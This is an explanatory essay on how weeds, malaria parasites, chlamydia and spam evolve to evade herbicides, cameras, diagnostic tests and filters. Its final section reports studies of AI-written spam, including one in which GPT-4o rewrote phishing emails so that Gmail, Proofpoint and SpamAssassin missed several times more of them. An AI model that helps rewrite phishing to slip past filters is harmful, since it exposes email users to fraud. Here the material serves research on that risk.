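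Paril and colleagues sequenced a glyphosate-resistant plant from New South Wales and compared its genome with those of five other species. Six of seven gene families involved in detoxification had significantly more members than expected. The gene family that encodes glyphosate's target had not expanded, but one of its genes showed signs of selection at one position. They suggest that the plant's resistance probably comes mainly from detoxification, perhaps with some contribution from a changed target.

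This is only weak evidence, because they sequenced one resistant plant and no susceptible ryegrass, so the extra genes may be typical of the species. If ryegrass had them long before anyone sprayed it, they would help explain why it evolves resistance so readily, but herbicides would not have produced them. The evidence for a changed target is weaker still, because perennial ryegrass has the same sequence at that position.

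### Rotation and mixtures

Farmers can try to slow resistance by alternating herbicides or mixing them in one tank. The best-known field comparison, *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (Evans, Tranel and colleagues, 2016), examines glyphosate resistance in a weed called waterhemp. It uses data from 105 Illinois grain farms, including more than 500 field-years of spraying records. Resistant waterhemp was most common where farmers often sprayed glyphosate, used few kinds of herbicide per year, and changed herbicides most from year to year. It was less likely where they mixed different kinds in the same application.

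A simple calculation shows why mixtures can work well, and when they don't. It assumes a plant that resists herbicide A but not herbicide B, with no fitness penalty for resistance. In the first case below, each herbicide kills every susceptible plant it touches, but 5% of plants are sheltered from the spray. In the second, the spray reaches every plant, but each herbicide kills only 90% of susceptible plants.

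| Situation | Resistant plants' advantage after A one year and B the next | Advantage after two years of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Complete kill, 5% sheltered | 20-fold | None |
| 90% kill, none sheltered | 10-fold | 100-fold |

When each herbicide is fully effective, B kills every A-resistant plant that the mixture touches, so resistance to A doesn't help a plant survive. When each is only partly effective, resistance to A helps in both years of the mixture but in only one year of the rotation. The mixture still leaves a tenth as many A-resistant plants alive as the rotation does, so it may be the better choice. A farmer who halves the dose of each herbicide to save money could lose much of the mixture's benefit.

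The Illinois result is only a correlation. Farmers who were already losing control of their waterhemp may have switched herbicides more often in response, which would make rotation look worse than it is. But the result is consistent with the evidence that bacteria cope better with phages applied one after another than with phages applied together.

Mixtures also have a weakness. If one mechanism lets a weed survive both herbicides, the mixture acts as a single detector. In *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off in resistance management*, Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020) studied blackgrass across England. Where farmers had used more mixtures, the researchers found less resistance specific to one herbicide, but more of a general mechanism linked to the breakdown of many.

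Neither strategy stops resistant seed from arriving from elsewhere. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that resistant late watergrass spread through California by seed from a mutant population already living in the Sacramento Valley, rather than by the same mutation arising again on each farm. A farmer whose resistant weeds arrive as seed may gain more from cleaning the harvester than from changing the herbicide.

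Getting people to act early is also a problem. University of Illinois' *New Illinois study explores adoption of robotic weeding to fight superweeds* describes an economic model in which maize farmers can add small hoeing robots to their herbicides. If a robot costs $20,000, a farmer who plans ahead should start buying when one waterhemp seed in a million is resistant. A farmer who looks only one year ahead waits until more than 5% are. That farmer makes more money for the first six years, but in year seven has to switch entirely to robots, using six per acre. The farmer who plans ahead never needs more than four per acre and can still use herbicides.

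The forward-looking plan depends partly on resistant waterhemp reproducing less, which lets susceptible plants recover when farmers spray less. Shadi Atallah, one of the researchers, warns that not all weeds reproduce less when they become resistant.

### Refuges for Bt crops

The largest test of refuges has been in insects. Bt maize and cotton contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants poisonous to certain pests. American regulators required many growers to plant some ordinary maize or cotton nearby, so that any resistant insects would have susceptible ones to mate with.

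In *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023) reviewed 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops, each covering one pest's response to one Bt toxin in one country. In 30 cases, the pest had not become less susceptible. In 17 there were early signs of resistance, and in 26 resistance had made the crop less effective in the field, up from three in 2005.

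In Arizona, growers planted refuges, and the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade. A later campaign that included releases of sterile moths eradicated it from American cotton. In India, few farmers planted refuges, and the bollworm had evolved resistance to the first type of Bt cotton by about 2010 and to a second type, which makes two toxins, by about 2015. Refuge theory predicts this contrast, although cotton farming in Arizona and India also differs in plenty of other ways.

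A further, unplanned test took place in China's Yangtze valley, where farmers began planting second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton. About a quarter of the resulting plants made no toxin. Pink bollworm there had begun to evolve resistance to the toxin, but it then became susceptible again.

Refuges failed against the western corn rootworm, although American farmers were required to plant them. In 2009, rootworms badly damaged Bt maize in some Iowa fields where farmers had grown the same type for at least three years in a row. The maize had never produced enough toxin to kill nearly all rootworms, so insects with partial resistance survived and bred.

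Weeds are a worse fit for this strategy. Many of them fertilise themselves, and weeds left in a refuge shed seed that will be a problem for years.

### Wild radish and the harvester

Weeds can evolve around control methods that don't use chemicals. Australian grain growers use harvest weed seed control, in which machinery collects or destroys the weed seeds that pass through the harvester. The harvester is a crude detector whose decision boundary is the height of its blade, so it takes seeds held above that height and leaves those below.

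Wild radish keeps nearly all its pods until harvest, which made it look like an ideal target for catching weed seeds with the harvester. GRDC's *'Intelligent' weeds evolve to evade controls* (2020) reports on surveys that began in Western Australia in 2001. The lowest pods were on average 20.3 centimetres above the ground in the control population and 8.3 centimetres in the population from cropped fields, which is below the nominal cutting height of 10 centimetres. The cropped population also flowered 11.5 days earlier. Catching seeds at harvest is still worthwhile because the harvester collects those higher up the plant, but the lowest pods now replenish the soil with seed each year.

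Although annual ryegrass has adapted well to herbicides, it showed no clear response to harvest weed seed control. It flowered earlier in intensively cropped fields whether or not growers used the method. Its seeds had also become more dormant, so some may now sprout after early-season weeding is over.

Cropped fields differ from control plots in many ways, including herbicides and competition from wheat. Earlier flowering in ryegrass appears to be a response to intensive cropping in general, and some of the change in wild radish could be too. But the drop in radish pod height to just below the blade suggests selection by the blade itself, and *Directional selection for flowering time* shows that wild radish evolves when researchers select on flowering time.

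### Will cameras select for mimics?

With camera-guided weeders, a weed's appearance again affects whether it survives, after decades in which survival depended mostly on its response to herbicides. These machines are becoming effective. Rutgers University's *Blast Them* (2025) reports that in field trials by Rutgers and Cornell, a laser weeder killed weeds half a centimetre from crop seedlings without damaging the crop. The weed scientist Stephen Duke wrote that such lasers "may soon revolutionize weed control in the developed world".

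Coleman argues that weeds will adapt to cameras as barnyardgrass did to hand weeding, and such adaptation has plenty of precedent. Besides barnyardgrass, GROW lists johnsongrass in sorghum and Mexican teosinte in maize as weeds that evolved to resemble their crops. Coleman's selection experiment showed that ryegrass has the heritable variation needed to adapt.

Law replies in the same article that computers make fewer mistakes than people because they don't get tired, bored or hot. But fewer mistakes also mean stronger selection for mimics. Suppose a mimic always survives. If tired workers miss 30% of ordinary weeds, a mimic is 3.3 times as likely to survive as an ordinary weed. If a machine misses 5%, the mimic is 20 times as likely. Unlike workers, who differ in what they overlook, machines with the same software all have the same blind spots, so a trait that protects a weed on one farm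 will protect it on the next.

How strongly a machine selects for mimicry also depends on how precisely it targets weeds. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sprayers that treat a whole weedy patch from those that treat single plants. Suppose a camera recognises 90% of ordinary seedlings and no mimics, and the herbicide kills 95% of the plants it hits. With plant-by-plant spraying, a mimic is about seven times as likely to survive as an ordinary weed. With patch spraying, a mimic that has five ordinary neighbours will almost certainly be sprayed along with them, so it is hardly more likely to survive than they are. The advantage returns once weeds are so sparse that a mimic often grows alone. Lasers are attractive because they hit one plant at a time, but for the same reason they select most strongly for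 mimicry.

Some robots avoid the problem by relying little on appearance. A hoe that runs between the rows removes whatever grows there, so even a weed that looks like maize would have to grow in the row to escape it.

Law's better argument is for infrared and multispectral sensors, since most current software relies on the same shapes, colours and textures that people use. Nobody knows how much heritable variation weeds have in the features these sensors would measure. Extra sensors could stay effective for a long time if there is little variation, but would work for only some years if there is a lot.

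Retraining should help too, because missed weeds, unlike missed spam, usually become obvious later. A barnyardgrass plant that passes for rice in spring is recognizable once it flowers. A machine that recorded the position of every seedling could return in summer, identify the weeds it had missed and add their spring photographs to its training data. The retrained software would still need some visible difference between the weed and rice seedlings to learn from.

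Changing the crop is another option, but weeds that cross with it can inherit the change. Growers in India once planted purple rice so that weeders could spot the green wild rice among it. The wild rice crossed with the crop, and within a few years much of it was purple too. Herbicide resistance has spread the same way in the United States, where *Recent crop-to-weed adaptive introgression* (2025) finds resistance genes widespread in weedy rice. Researchers in California have tried a marker that weeds can't inherit. They apply a fluorescent dye to the crop before planting, and a camera can then detect it.

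Coleman's general advice is never to rely on one tool. A herbicide sprayed over the whole field before the crop emerges kills mimics and ordinary weeds at the same rate, so it doesn't reduce the relative advantage of mimicry. But it leaves fewer weeds of every kind, so there are fewer chances for a good mimic to appear.

Nobody has reported a weed population in the field that evolved to look like a crop because of a camera. This is only weak evidence that it won't happen, because camera-guided machines are new and still uncommon, most weeds breed once a year, and companies change their software before selection has had long to act. Such evolution would also be easy to miss, since a farmer who found more ryegrass in the wheat might blame the weather, the nozzles or herbicide resistance. Checking would require seed saved from before the cameras arrived.

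## Malaria parasites in the field and the tests that find them

Unlike weeds that evade cameras, malaria parasites that evade the most common rapid test have already spread through much of the Horn of Africa.

The test needs only a drop of blood from a fingertip. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, releases a protein called HRP2 into the blood. Antibodies on the test strip bind to HRP2, and a coloured line appears. HRP2 is a convenient marker because it is abundant, has many repeated sites where antibodies can attach, and comes from no other malaria parasite that infects people. The antibodies also bind somewhat to a similar protein, HRP3, whose gene is on a different chromosome.

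Rogier, McCaffery and colleagues (2022), in *Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 Gene Deletions*, measured the combined amount of the two proteins these genes encode in blood from 296 infected people in Djibouti City. In more than two thirds of these people, the parasites lacked both genes.

| Genes the parasites had | Infections | Average HRP2 and HRP3, picograms per millilitre |
|---|---|---|
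| hrp2 and hrp3 | 37 | 10,794 |
| hrp2 only | 51 | 18,017 |
| hrp3 only | 5 | 421 |
| Neither | 203 | 2 |

The test still detects parasites that have lost only hrp3. It misses some that have lost only hrp2, though HRP3 can still turn the test positive, as it did in 12 of 26 such infections in Ethiopia. The test almost never detects parasites that lack both genes.

The selection pressure comes from the treatment that follows a positive result, not from the test itself. Ethiopia's policy, for example, requires a positive rapid test or a microscope diagnosis before treatment. A patient whose test misses the parasites may go home untreated, and mosquitoes can then carry those parasites to other people. A clinic that gave drugs to everyone with a fever wouldn't favour parasites that lack hrp2, though it would use far more drugs and so favour drug resistance.

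### The Ethiopian survey

Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, tested 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near the borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. Relying on HRP2 alone would have missed the parasites the study was meant to find, so each person took two rapid tests, one of which also detected the *P. falciparum* form of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that malaria parasites use in their energy metabolism.

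Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum* on any test line, 361 (13.3%) were positive for LDH but negative for HRP2 on both tests. Some of these results could have had causes other than a missing hrp2 gene, so the researchers ran genetic tests on 176 of the samples and found the gene missing in 73%. They multiplied 13.3% by 73% to estimate that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of hrp2 deletions. Regional estimates ranged from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray.

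The true share of parasites without hrp2 is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out those that the test still detected because they made HRP3. The estimate also leaves out people without symptoms, who had no reason to visit a clinic.

The DNA around the missing gene provides evidence of recent selection. When a mutation spreads quickly, parasites that carry it have nearly identical DNA around it, because recombination with other parasites takes many generations to break up the shared stretch. Feleke and colleagues measured this similarity with a score that is 1 when every parasite carrying a given version of a gene has the same neighbouring DNA. For parasites without hrp2, the score was still 0.968 at the end of the 28,000 DNA letters they examined. For parasites with hrp2, it fell quickly with distance from the gene. All the hrp2 deletions had the same structure, so they probably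 descend from a single event.

Around hrp3, the score fell below 0.5 within about 1,000 letters, whether or not the gene was present. The hrp3 deletions must therefore be older, have arisen many times, or both.

This is good evidence that something recently favoured parasites without hrp2, but it doesn't show that the rapid test was the cause. The deletion also removes neighbouring genes, and losing one of those might have been the advantage. HRP2 may also contribute to severe malaria. If parasites without it make people less ill, fewer people infected with them would seek treatment, and the parasites would have an advantage even in a country with no rapid tests.

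### Missing genes before widespread testing

Parasites collected before the tests were common can help separate these explanations. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 74 stored samples. Two lacked both genes, 21 lacked only hrp3, and none lacked only hrp2.

The finding rules out the simplest explanation, that the deletions appeared only after HRP2 testing became widespread. The test is also unlikely to explain the hrp3 deletions, because they were already in more than a quarter of the samples and a parasite that lacks only hrp3 still tests positive.

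The finding is still compatible with the claim that testing made hrp2 deletions spread. The 2009 samples show that some parasites could already evade the tests, so testing could favour them. The samples also suggest why evasion could spread so readily in Ethiopia. A parasite normally needs two deletions to evade the tests, but many Ethiopian parasites had already lost hrp3 for some other reason and only had to lose hrp2. Feleke and colleagues had proposed this sequence four years earlier.

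The samples can't show how much more common hrp2 deletions became after 2009. Two of the 74 had deletions, or 2.7%, but with so few samples the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.3% to about 9%. Most of the samples came from Jimma in the southwest, while the later survey covered areas along the northern and western borders. Also, 2009 is an imperfect baseline because Ethiopia had introduced rapid tests in 2004, although they weren't yet in wide use.

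The strongest reason to doubt that testing is the whole explanation comes from Peru, where researchers first found these parasites in patients in 2010. Deletions were common in the Peruvian Amazon even though clinics there had never relied on HRP2 tests, and nobody knows what advantage the parasites with deletions had.

Comparisons elsewhere in Africa gave mixed results. *Evolution of pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 deletions in Equatorial Guinea* compares samples collected 18 years apart. Both deletions existed before rapid tests arrived, then rose to more than 15%. But Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions*, found few deletions in archived Kenyan samples from either before or after the nationwide rollout. Using the tests evidently doesn't always make deletions common, at least not quickly.

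### Ethiopia since the survey

Later Ethiopian surveys found more missed infections, though their figures need careful reading. Mekonen, Dugassa and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia*, genotyped 249 infections from 2022. They found hrp2 deletions in 27.3% and hrp3 deletions in 30.5%, added the two together, and concluded that deletions had caused false negatives in 57.8% of patients. That figure can't be right, because parasites missing only hrp3 still make HRP2. It also conflicts with their finding that the rapid test detected 76.5% of infections.

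In northern Ethiopia, malaria parasites may be combining test evasion with drug resistance. *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I and HRP2-based RDT* (Zeleke, Fola and colleagues, 2025) examines a mutation that gives partial resistance to artemisinin, the main malaria drug. The preprint, *Artemisinin resistant kelch13 R622I and RDT negativity approaching predominance in northern Ethiopia*, reports on 903 people with falciparum malaria. HRP2 tests were negative for 48.3% of those whose parasites had the mutation and 30.7% of the rest. A parasite with both traits can escape the test and is harder to kill if a clinic treats the patient anyway.

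The association doesn't prove that one trait helps the other spread. The resistance mutation was more common in one of the two districts studied, so if negative tests were more common there too, pooling the districts could produce the association. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that neither genetic change has yet undermined treatment in Ethiopia.

### Eritrea withdraws the test

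Eritrea introduced HRP2 tests in 2006. In 2014, several health facilities reported negative results for patients whose parasites were plainly visible under a microscope. Berhane, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein*, describe how the health ministry traced the cause.

It first checked 12 facilities and found that the tests had missed 41 of 50 falciparum cases. Investigators found no problems with storage or use. Tests retrieved from the field worked normally on reference samples in a laboratory, which was evidence against faulty manufacture. As in the time-shift experiments with phages, trying the same test on old and new cases showed that the cases had changed.

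In March 2016, researchers took blood from 50 patients with falciparum malaria at two hospitals. Parasites without hrp2 had infected 21 of 26 patients at Ghindae (81%) and 10 of 24 at Massawa (42%). The parasites in all 31 of these infections also lacked hrp3. The HRP2 test missed all 31 and detected the other 19. A rapid test for LDH was positive for every patient.

That year Eritrea became the first African country to withdraw HRP2 tests nationwide. For six months, health workers without microscopes treated suspected malaria without testing for it. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the two-step procedure the country settled on in 2018. A first test detects LDH from any malaria parasite, and patients who test positive take a second test to identify the species. The second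 test still uses HRP2, but by then the health worker already knows that the patient has malaria.

Mihreteab and colleagues surveyed 715 infections in 2019 to find out what had happened to the deletions.

| Year | Place | Infections tested | Lacked hrp2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ghindae Hospital | 26 | 81% |
| 2016 | Massawa Hospital | 24 | 42% |
| 2019 | Anseba zone | 107 | 27% |
| 2019 | Gash Barka zone | 512 | 6% |
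| 2019 | Debub zone | 96 | 5% |

Overall, 9.4% of the 2019 samples lacked hrp2, compared with 62% in 2016. The two surveys had no sites in common, so the difference doesn't establish that deletions fell sharply after the test was withdrawn. Mihreteab and colleagues had planned to return to Ghindae and Massawa, but those hospitals had so few malaria patients that they supplied no samples. The researchers had also chosen the 2016 hospitals partly because their region had reported many false negatives, so the 62% was not a national estimate.

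The most comparable figures are from Gash Barka, where an earlier study found hrp2 deletions in 10.8% of samples from 2013 and 2014. The 2019 figure was 6.4%, a much smaller difference.

A real fall from 62% to 9.4% would also be surprisingly fast, since evasion usually disappears slowly after a detector is withdrawn. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* estimates that parasites without hrp2 cause 3.6% fewer new infections than ordinary ones. At that rate, the fall would take about 75 rounds of transmission, or more than six years even if each round lasts only a month. The estimate is based on a few surveys, and the disadvantage could be larger, but differences between the sites probably explain much of the gap.

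In either case, Eritrea can't safely go back to its old tests, because 7.6% of infections in 2019 still lacked both genes. Repeating the survey at the same nine facilities would show whether deletions are really declining.

### When to switch

WHO (2026) recommends that countries change tests when hrp2 deletions cause HRP2 tests to miss more than 5% of cases. A threshold makes sense because LDH tests have generally been less sensitive. If an LDH test misses an extra 5% of ordinary infections, a country that switches when deletions hide only 1% of cases will miss more patients than before. But a rule based on current missed cases doesn't account for how fast deletions are spreading. By the time a survey finds 5%, they may be spreading quickly, and buying new tests and retraining health workers takes time.

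*Global risk* (2025) tries to predict where this will happen. Its model simulates people, mosquitoes, and parasites with and without hrp2. The inputs for each region include how common malaria is, how many sick people seek treatment, which tests clinics use, and how often staff treat patients despite a negative result. The model also accounts for infections that tests detect through HRP3. The researchers ran 43,740 simulations and trained a statistical model on the results to predict how fast deletions would spread in each region.

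They then estimated how long it would take for the share of cases missed to rise from 1% to 5%. In 73 of 106 countries, at least one region would pass 5% within 20 years. This is a measure of vulnerability more than a forecast, because it assumes that every region starts at 1% and uses only HRP2 tests. Rwanda, for example, scores as high risk but mainly uses other tests. When the researchers started from the deletions found so far and the tests actually in use, they found that in 28 of 49 African countries, at least one region had already passed 5% or would do so within 20 years. This estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that unsurveyed countries have no deletions.

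Transmission level mattered most. Selection for deletions was notably stronger where fewer than 20% of children aged two to ten had parasites visible under a microscope. In the parts of Central and West Africa with the most malaria, the model predicts that reaching 5% would take more than 40 years.

There are two main reasons. People who are frequently infected build up immunity, so many of their later infections cause no symptoms and nobody tests them. These infections are a refuge where parasites with hrp2 survive just as well as those without it. People in such places also tend to carry several strains at once, and a strain without hrp2 gets treated if any other strain in the same person turns the test positive.

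Suppose 5% of strains lack hrp2 and HRP3 plays no part. A strain with the deletion always escapes the test if it is the only one in the patient, but if each patient carries three unrelated strains, it escapes only when the other two also lack hrp2, which happens one time in 400. In such mixed infections, deletions give almost no advantage while they are rare, much like a recessive resistance gene in insects. In Feleke and colleagues' survey, 88% of the infections they could sequence had only one strain, so a strain with the deletion would usually escape the test there.

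So a country that reduces malaria also strengthens selection for parasites its test can't detect.

The predictions for individual regions are much less certain than the general pattern. In Yobe, Nigeria, estimates of malaria prevalence in 2020 ranged from 10% to 40%. Across that range, the time missed cases would take to rise from 1% to 5% varies from less than six years to more than 20. The model also rates most of Kenya as high risk, although Kivecu and colleagues found few deletions in their archived samples. Where malaria is very rare, a deletion may disappear by chance before it spreads. The model can't explain how deletions became common in South America, because it includes only the selection that testing creates.

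### The replacement tests

Until recently, a country that wanted to switch had few good options. As late as October 2025, WHO had not approved any test that used LDH to detect *P. falciparum* and also distinguished it from *P. vivax*, another common malaria parasite. Several of the worst-affected countries have both species and need such a test.

In April 2026, ten years after Eritrea withdrew its HRP2 tests, WHO prequalified three new rapid tests that target the *P. falciparum* form of LDH. Prequalification means that the tests meet WHO's standards for quality and performance.

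The main advantage of the new tests is that they detect LDH, a protein that WHO says the parasite "cannot easily shed". HRP2 was easy to detect, but parasites can complete their life cycle without it. LDH should be much harder to lose because it is an enzyme involved in energy metabolism. It might still change shape so that the antibodies no longer bind, but the tests are too new for there to be field evidence on whether that will happen.

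*Global risk* suggests borrowing two strategies from the management of drug resistance. The first is to use tests that detect both HRP2 and LDH, so a parasite would need two changes to escape detection. A parasite without hrp2 might still have a slight advantage, because the LDH line would miss some light infections that HRP2 would have revealed. The second is to use different tests within the same population, so a parasite that escapes one test is likely to face another in the next patient. No field trial has tested either strategy against deletions.

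### Chlamydia in Sweden

The malaria evidence would be stronger if neighbouring regions had used different tests for years. Something like this happened in Sweden with tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterium.

Laboratories detect chlamydia by copying a particular stretch of its DNA until there is enough to measure. In 2006, Swedish researchers discovered a variant that had lost 377 letters of DNA, including the stretch that two widely used tests, from Abbott and Roche, were designed to copy. A third common test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted different DNA and could detect the variant. Many chlamydia infections cause no symptoms, so infected people who tested negative had little reason to seek treatment.

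Different counties used different tests, so the counties that used the third test can serve as a comparison group. If the blind spot helped the variant spread, the variant should have become more common in counties that used Abbott or Roche. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner et al., 2008) found it across the whole country, regardless of which test laboratories used. The tests may still have selected for it, because people carry infections across county borders. A variant that multiplies where laboratories miss it will keep reaching counties that can detect it. The nationwide spread does show that a region can't fully protect itself by using a better detector than its neighbours. The variant samples were also genetically very similar, which suggests that, like the hrp2 deletion in Ethiopia, the variant had emerged recently and spread from one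 source.

A different chlamydia test later failed in a similar way. In 2019, researchers in Finland found a variant that the Aptima Combo 2 test could miss because of a single changed letter of DNA. *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection* reports that the variant accounted for 81 of 97 Norwegian samples on which that test and a related one had disagreed. Looking at these disagreements was an efficient way for laboratories to find the variant, though the figure doesn't show its share of all Norwegian infections.

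Updating the DNA test for chlamydia is relatively easy because the bacterium has plenty of other DNA to target. *Sensitivity, specificity, inclusivity and exclusivity of the updated Aptima Combo 2 assay* describes a new version that detects the variants its predecessor missed. Updating a cheap malaria strip is harder because the strip has to detect a protein that is abundant in the blood, and there are few to choose from.

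## The record of spam and fraud filters

A malaria test detects one protein, whereas a spam filter can use every word of a message, and its owner can update it overnight. But spammers can rewrite a message in minutes, so spammers and filter owners both adapt much faster than parasites and clinics do.

### How a filter scores a message

SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, runs hundreds of tests on each message, including one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Each test that a message matches changes its score, and by default the filter classifies messages that score above 5 as spam.

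A learned filter calculates its own scores from messages people have sorted. Suppose "refinance" is 40 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "meeting" is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. A naive Bayes filter multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 40 if it contains "refinance" and divides them by 10 if it contains "meeting". Starting from even odds, a message with both words has 4 to 1 odds of being spam, or an 80% probability. Adding another word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail lowers the probability to 29%.

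A filter's decisions should also depend on how much of the incoming mail is spam. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes a user whose mail varied from 32% to 90% spam within a month. If blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as delivering spam, a filter should block only messages that are more than 91% likely to be spam. A message whose words multiply the odds of spam by 10 is 82% likely to be spam when 32% of mail is spam, and 99% likely when 90% is, so the filter should deliver it in the first case and block it in the second. A filter that assumes a constant share of spam will therefore make mistakes even if spammers don't change their messages.

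Spammers can find out what gets through by running SpamAssassin on their drafts. If a filter is private, they can open an account with the provider and see where test messages land. Attackers also seem to be using AI to test which wordings get past filters, according to *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) by Barracuda, which sells email security.

People expected spam to adapt to filters from the start. In 2002, a message on the mailing list of SpamBayes, a learned filter, predicted that only spam resembling ordinary mail would survive. Van Rossum (2002) replied in *Spamvolution* that he would welcome spam that read more like ordinary mail, and agreed that spammers and filters were in an arms race.

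### Tricks that died out and tricks that lasted

By 2003, spammers were putting dots inside words ("v.ia.g.ra"), splitting words with invisible HTML comments, and padding messages with ordinary words that the reader wouldn't notice. Some developers responded with filters that removed the dots and comments before classifying the text, and counted them as extra evidence of spam.

In 2006, Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin's tests to trace the rise and fall of spammers' techniques in a large archive. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), using 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007.

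| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of the techniques died out, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb didn't publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. They counted a technique as extinct if it was consistently absent from their collection, which could include techniques that had never appeared in it.

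*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) found that most spamming techniques became less common once SpamAssassin had a rule for them, but that some spread.

| What the rule detects | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
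| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2% | 9% |

Five of the ten persistent techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself. Spammers can easily stop using capitals, but those who send mail through thousands of hijacked home computers may find it harder to disguise those computers. However, spammers were also moving to hijacked computers during this period, which could have made these signs more common regardless of the filters.

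It is also unclear how much of the decline in other techniques the filter caused. People write rules for tricks that are already common, and a trick at the height of its popularity is likely to decline even without a rule. The use of HTML to disguise words, for example, began to fall at the end of 2003. Guerra and colleagues attribute this to detection, but SpamAssassin's rules for it first appeared in the release of June 2004. Those rules can't have started the decline, though other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

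### Old filters on later mail

Guerra and colleagues also ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 and grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The bottom row weights each group by its size.

| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by most releases | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
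| Prevalent from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All messages | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

These rates understate how well the filters worked in practice, because the researchers switched off the blacklists that SpamAssassin also uses. The comparison between groups is more informative. The 2005 release, if frozen, would still have caught most of the familiar spam but missed nearly all the messages that began to spread two years later.

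Old releases sometimes did better than newer ones. The 2002 release caught 18% of the group that grew from 2007, while the 2007 release caught none of it. SpamAssassin's developers regularly deleted rules that no longer seemed useful, including 347 of the original 655 in the 2003 release. Deleting rules can let through spam that the filter used to catch. The 2009 release caught none of the oldest group, which had become slightly more common again in recent years.

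Guerra and colleagues found that each filter release was best suited to spam from the previous year. The 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. They infer that spammers adapted as soon as the release came out. That may be partly true, but the 2007 release was also compared with the 2009 release, whose developers had already seen the spam of 2007, so it could have matched the most rules less often without catching a smaller share of spam.

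Some spammers don't keep up with new filters. In 2010, the newest release was the best match for only 60% of spam, presumably because some spammers used old mailing software or didn't know that their tricks had stopped working. Guerra and colleagues therefore suggest combining old and new filters, which would make sense for an operator stuck in a cycle. They tested the filters only on spam, so they couldn't measure how many legitimate emails a combination would block.

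### AI-written spam

The largest study of AI-written spam is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda. They assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often their AI-text detectors wrongly flagged human writing. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam in Barracuda's data and 14% of the "business email compromise" attacks, which typically ask a senior employee to transfer money.

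The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed no more urgency than human-written ones. Hao said in Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) that attackers use AI mainly to improve their writing rather than to change their strategy. He added that this makes spam harder to detect, and Barracuda says the better writing "likely" helps emails get past filters. Their data can't confirm this, because they include only emails that Barracuda had already caught.

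Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) gives data on phishing emails that got past filters. These emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or clicking malicious links. Hoxhunt sells training against them and collects reports from its users. The share of reported emails written by AI held steady at 1% to 4%, then jumped to 56% in December 2025 and fell to 40% in January 2026. The rise from 4% to 56% multiplied the odds that a reported email was written by AI by about 30. A jump that large followed by a fall looks more like a few big campaigns, or a change in how Hoxhunt labels emails, than a gradual spread of evaders.

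Before December, AI-written emails seemed to be less common among emails that got through filters than among those a filter caught, which doesn't support the idea that they were much better at evading filters. The comparison is weak, though, because Barracuda and Hoxhunt have different customers, count different kinds of email and may identify AI text differently.

A controlled test gives clearer evidence that AI can help with evasion when asked. For *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails to get past filters, then counted how many each filter missed.

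| Filter | Missed, original emails | Missed, rewritten from instructions | Missed, rewritten from instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |

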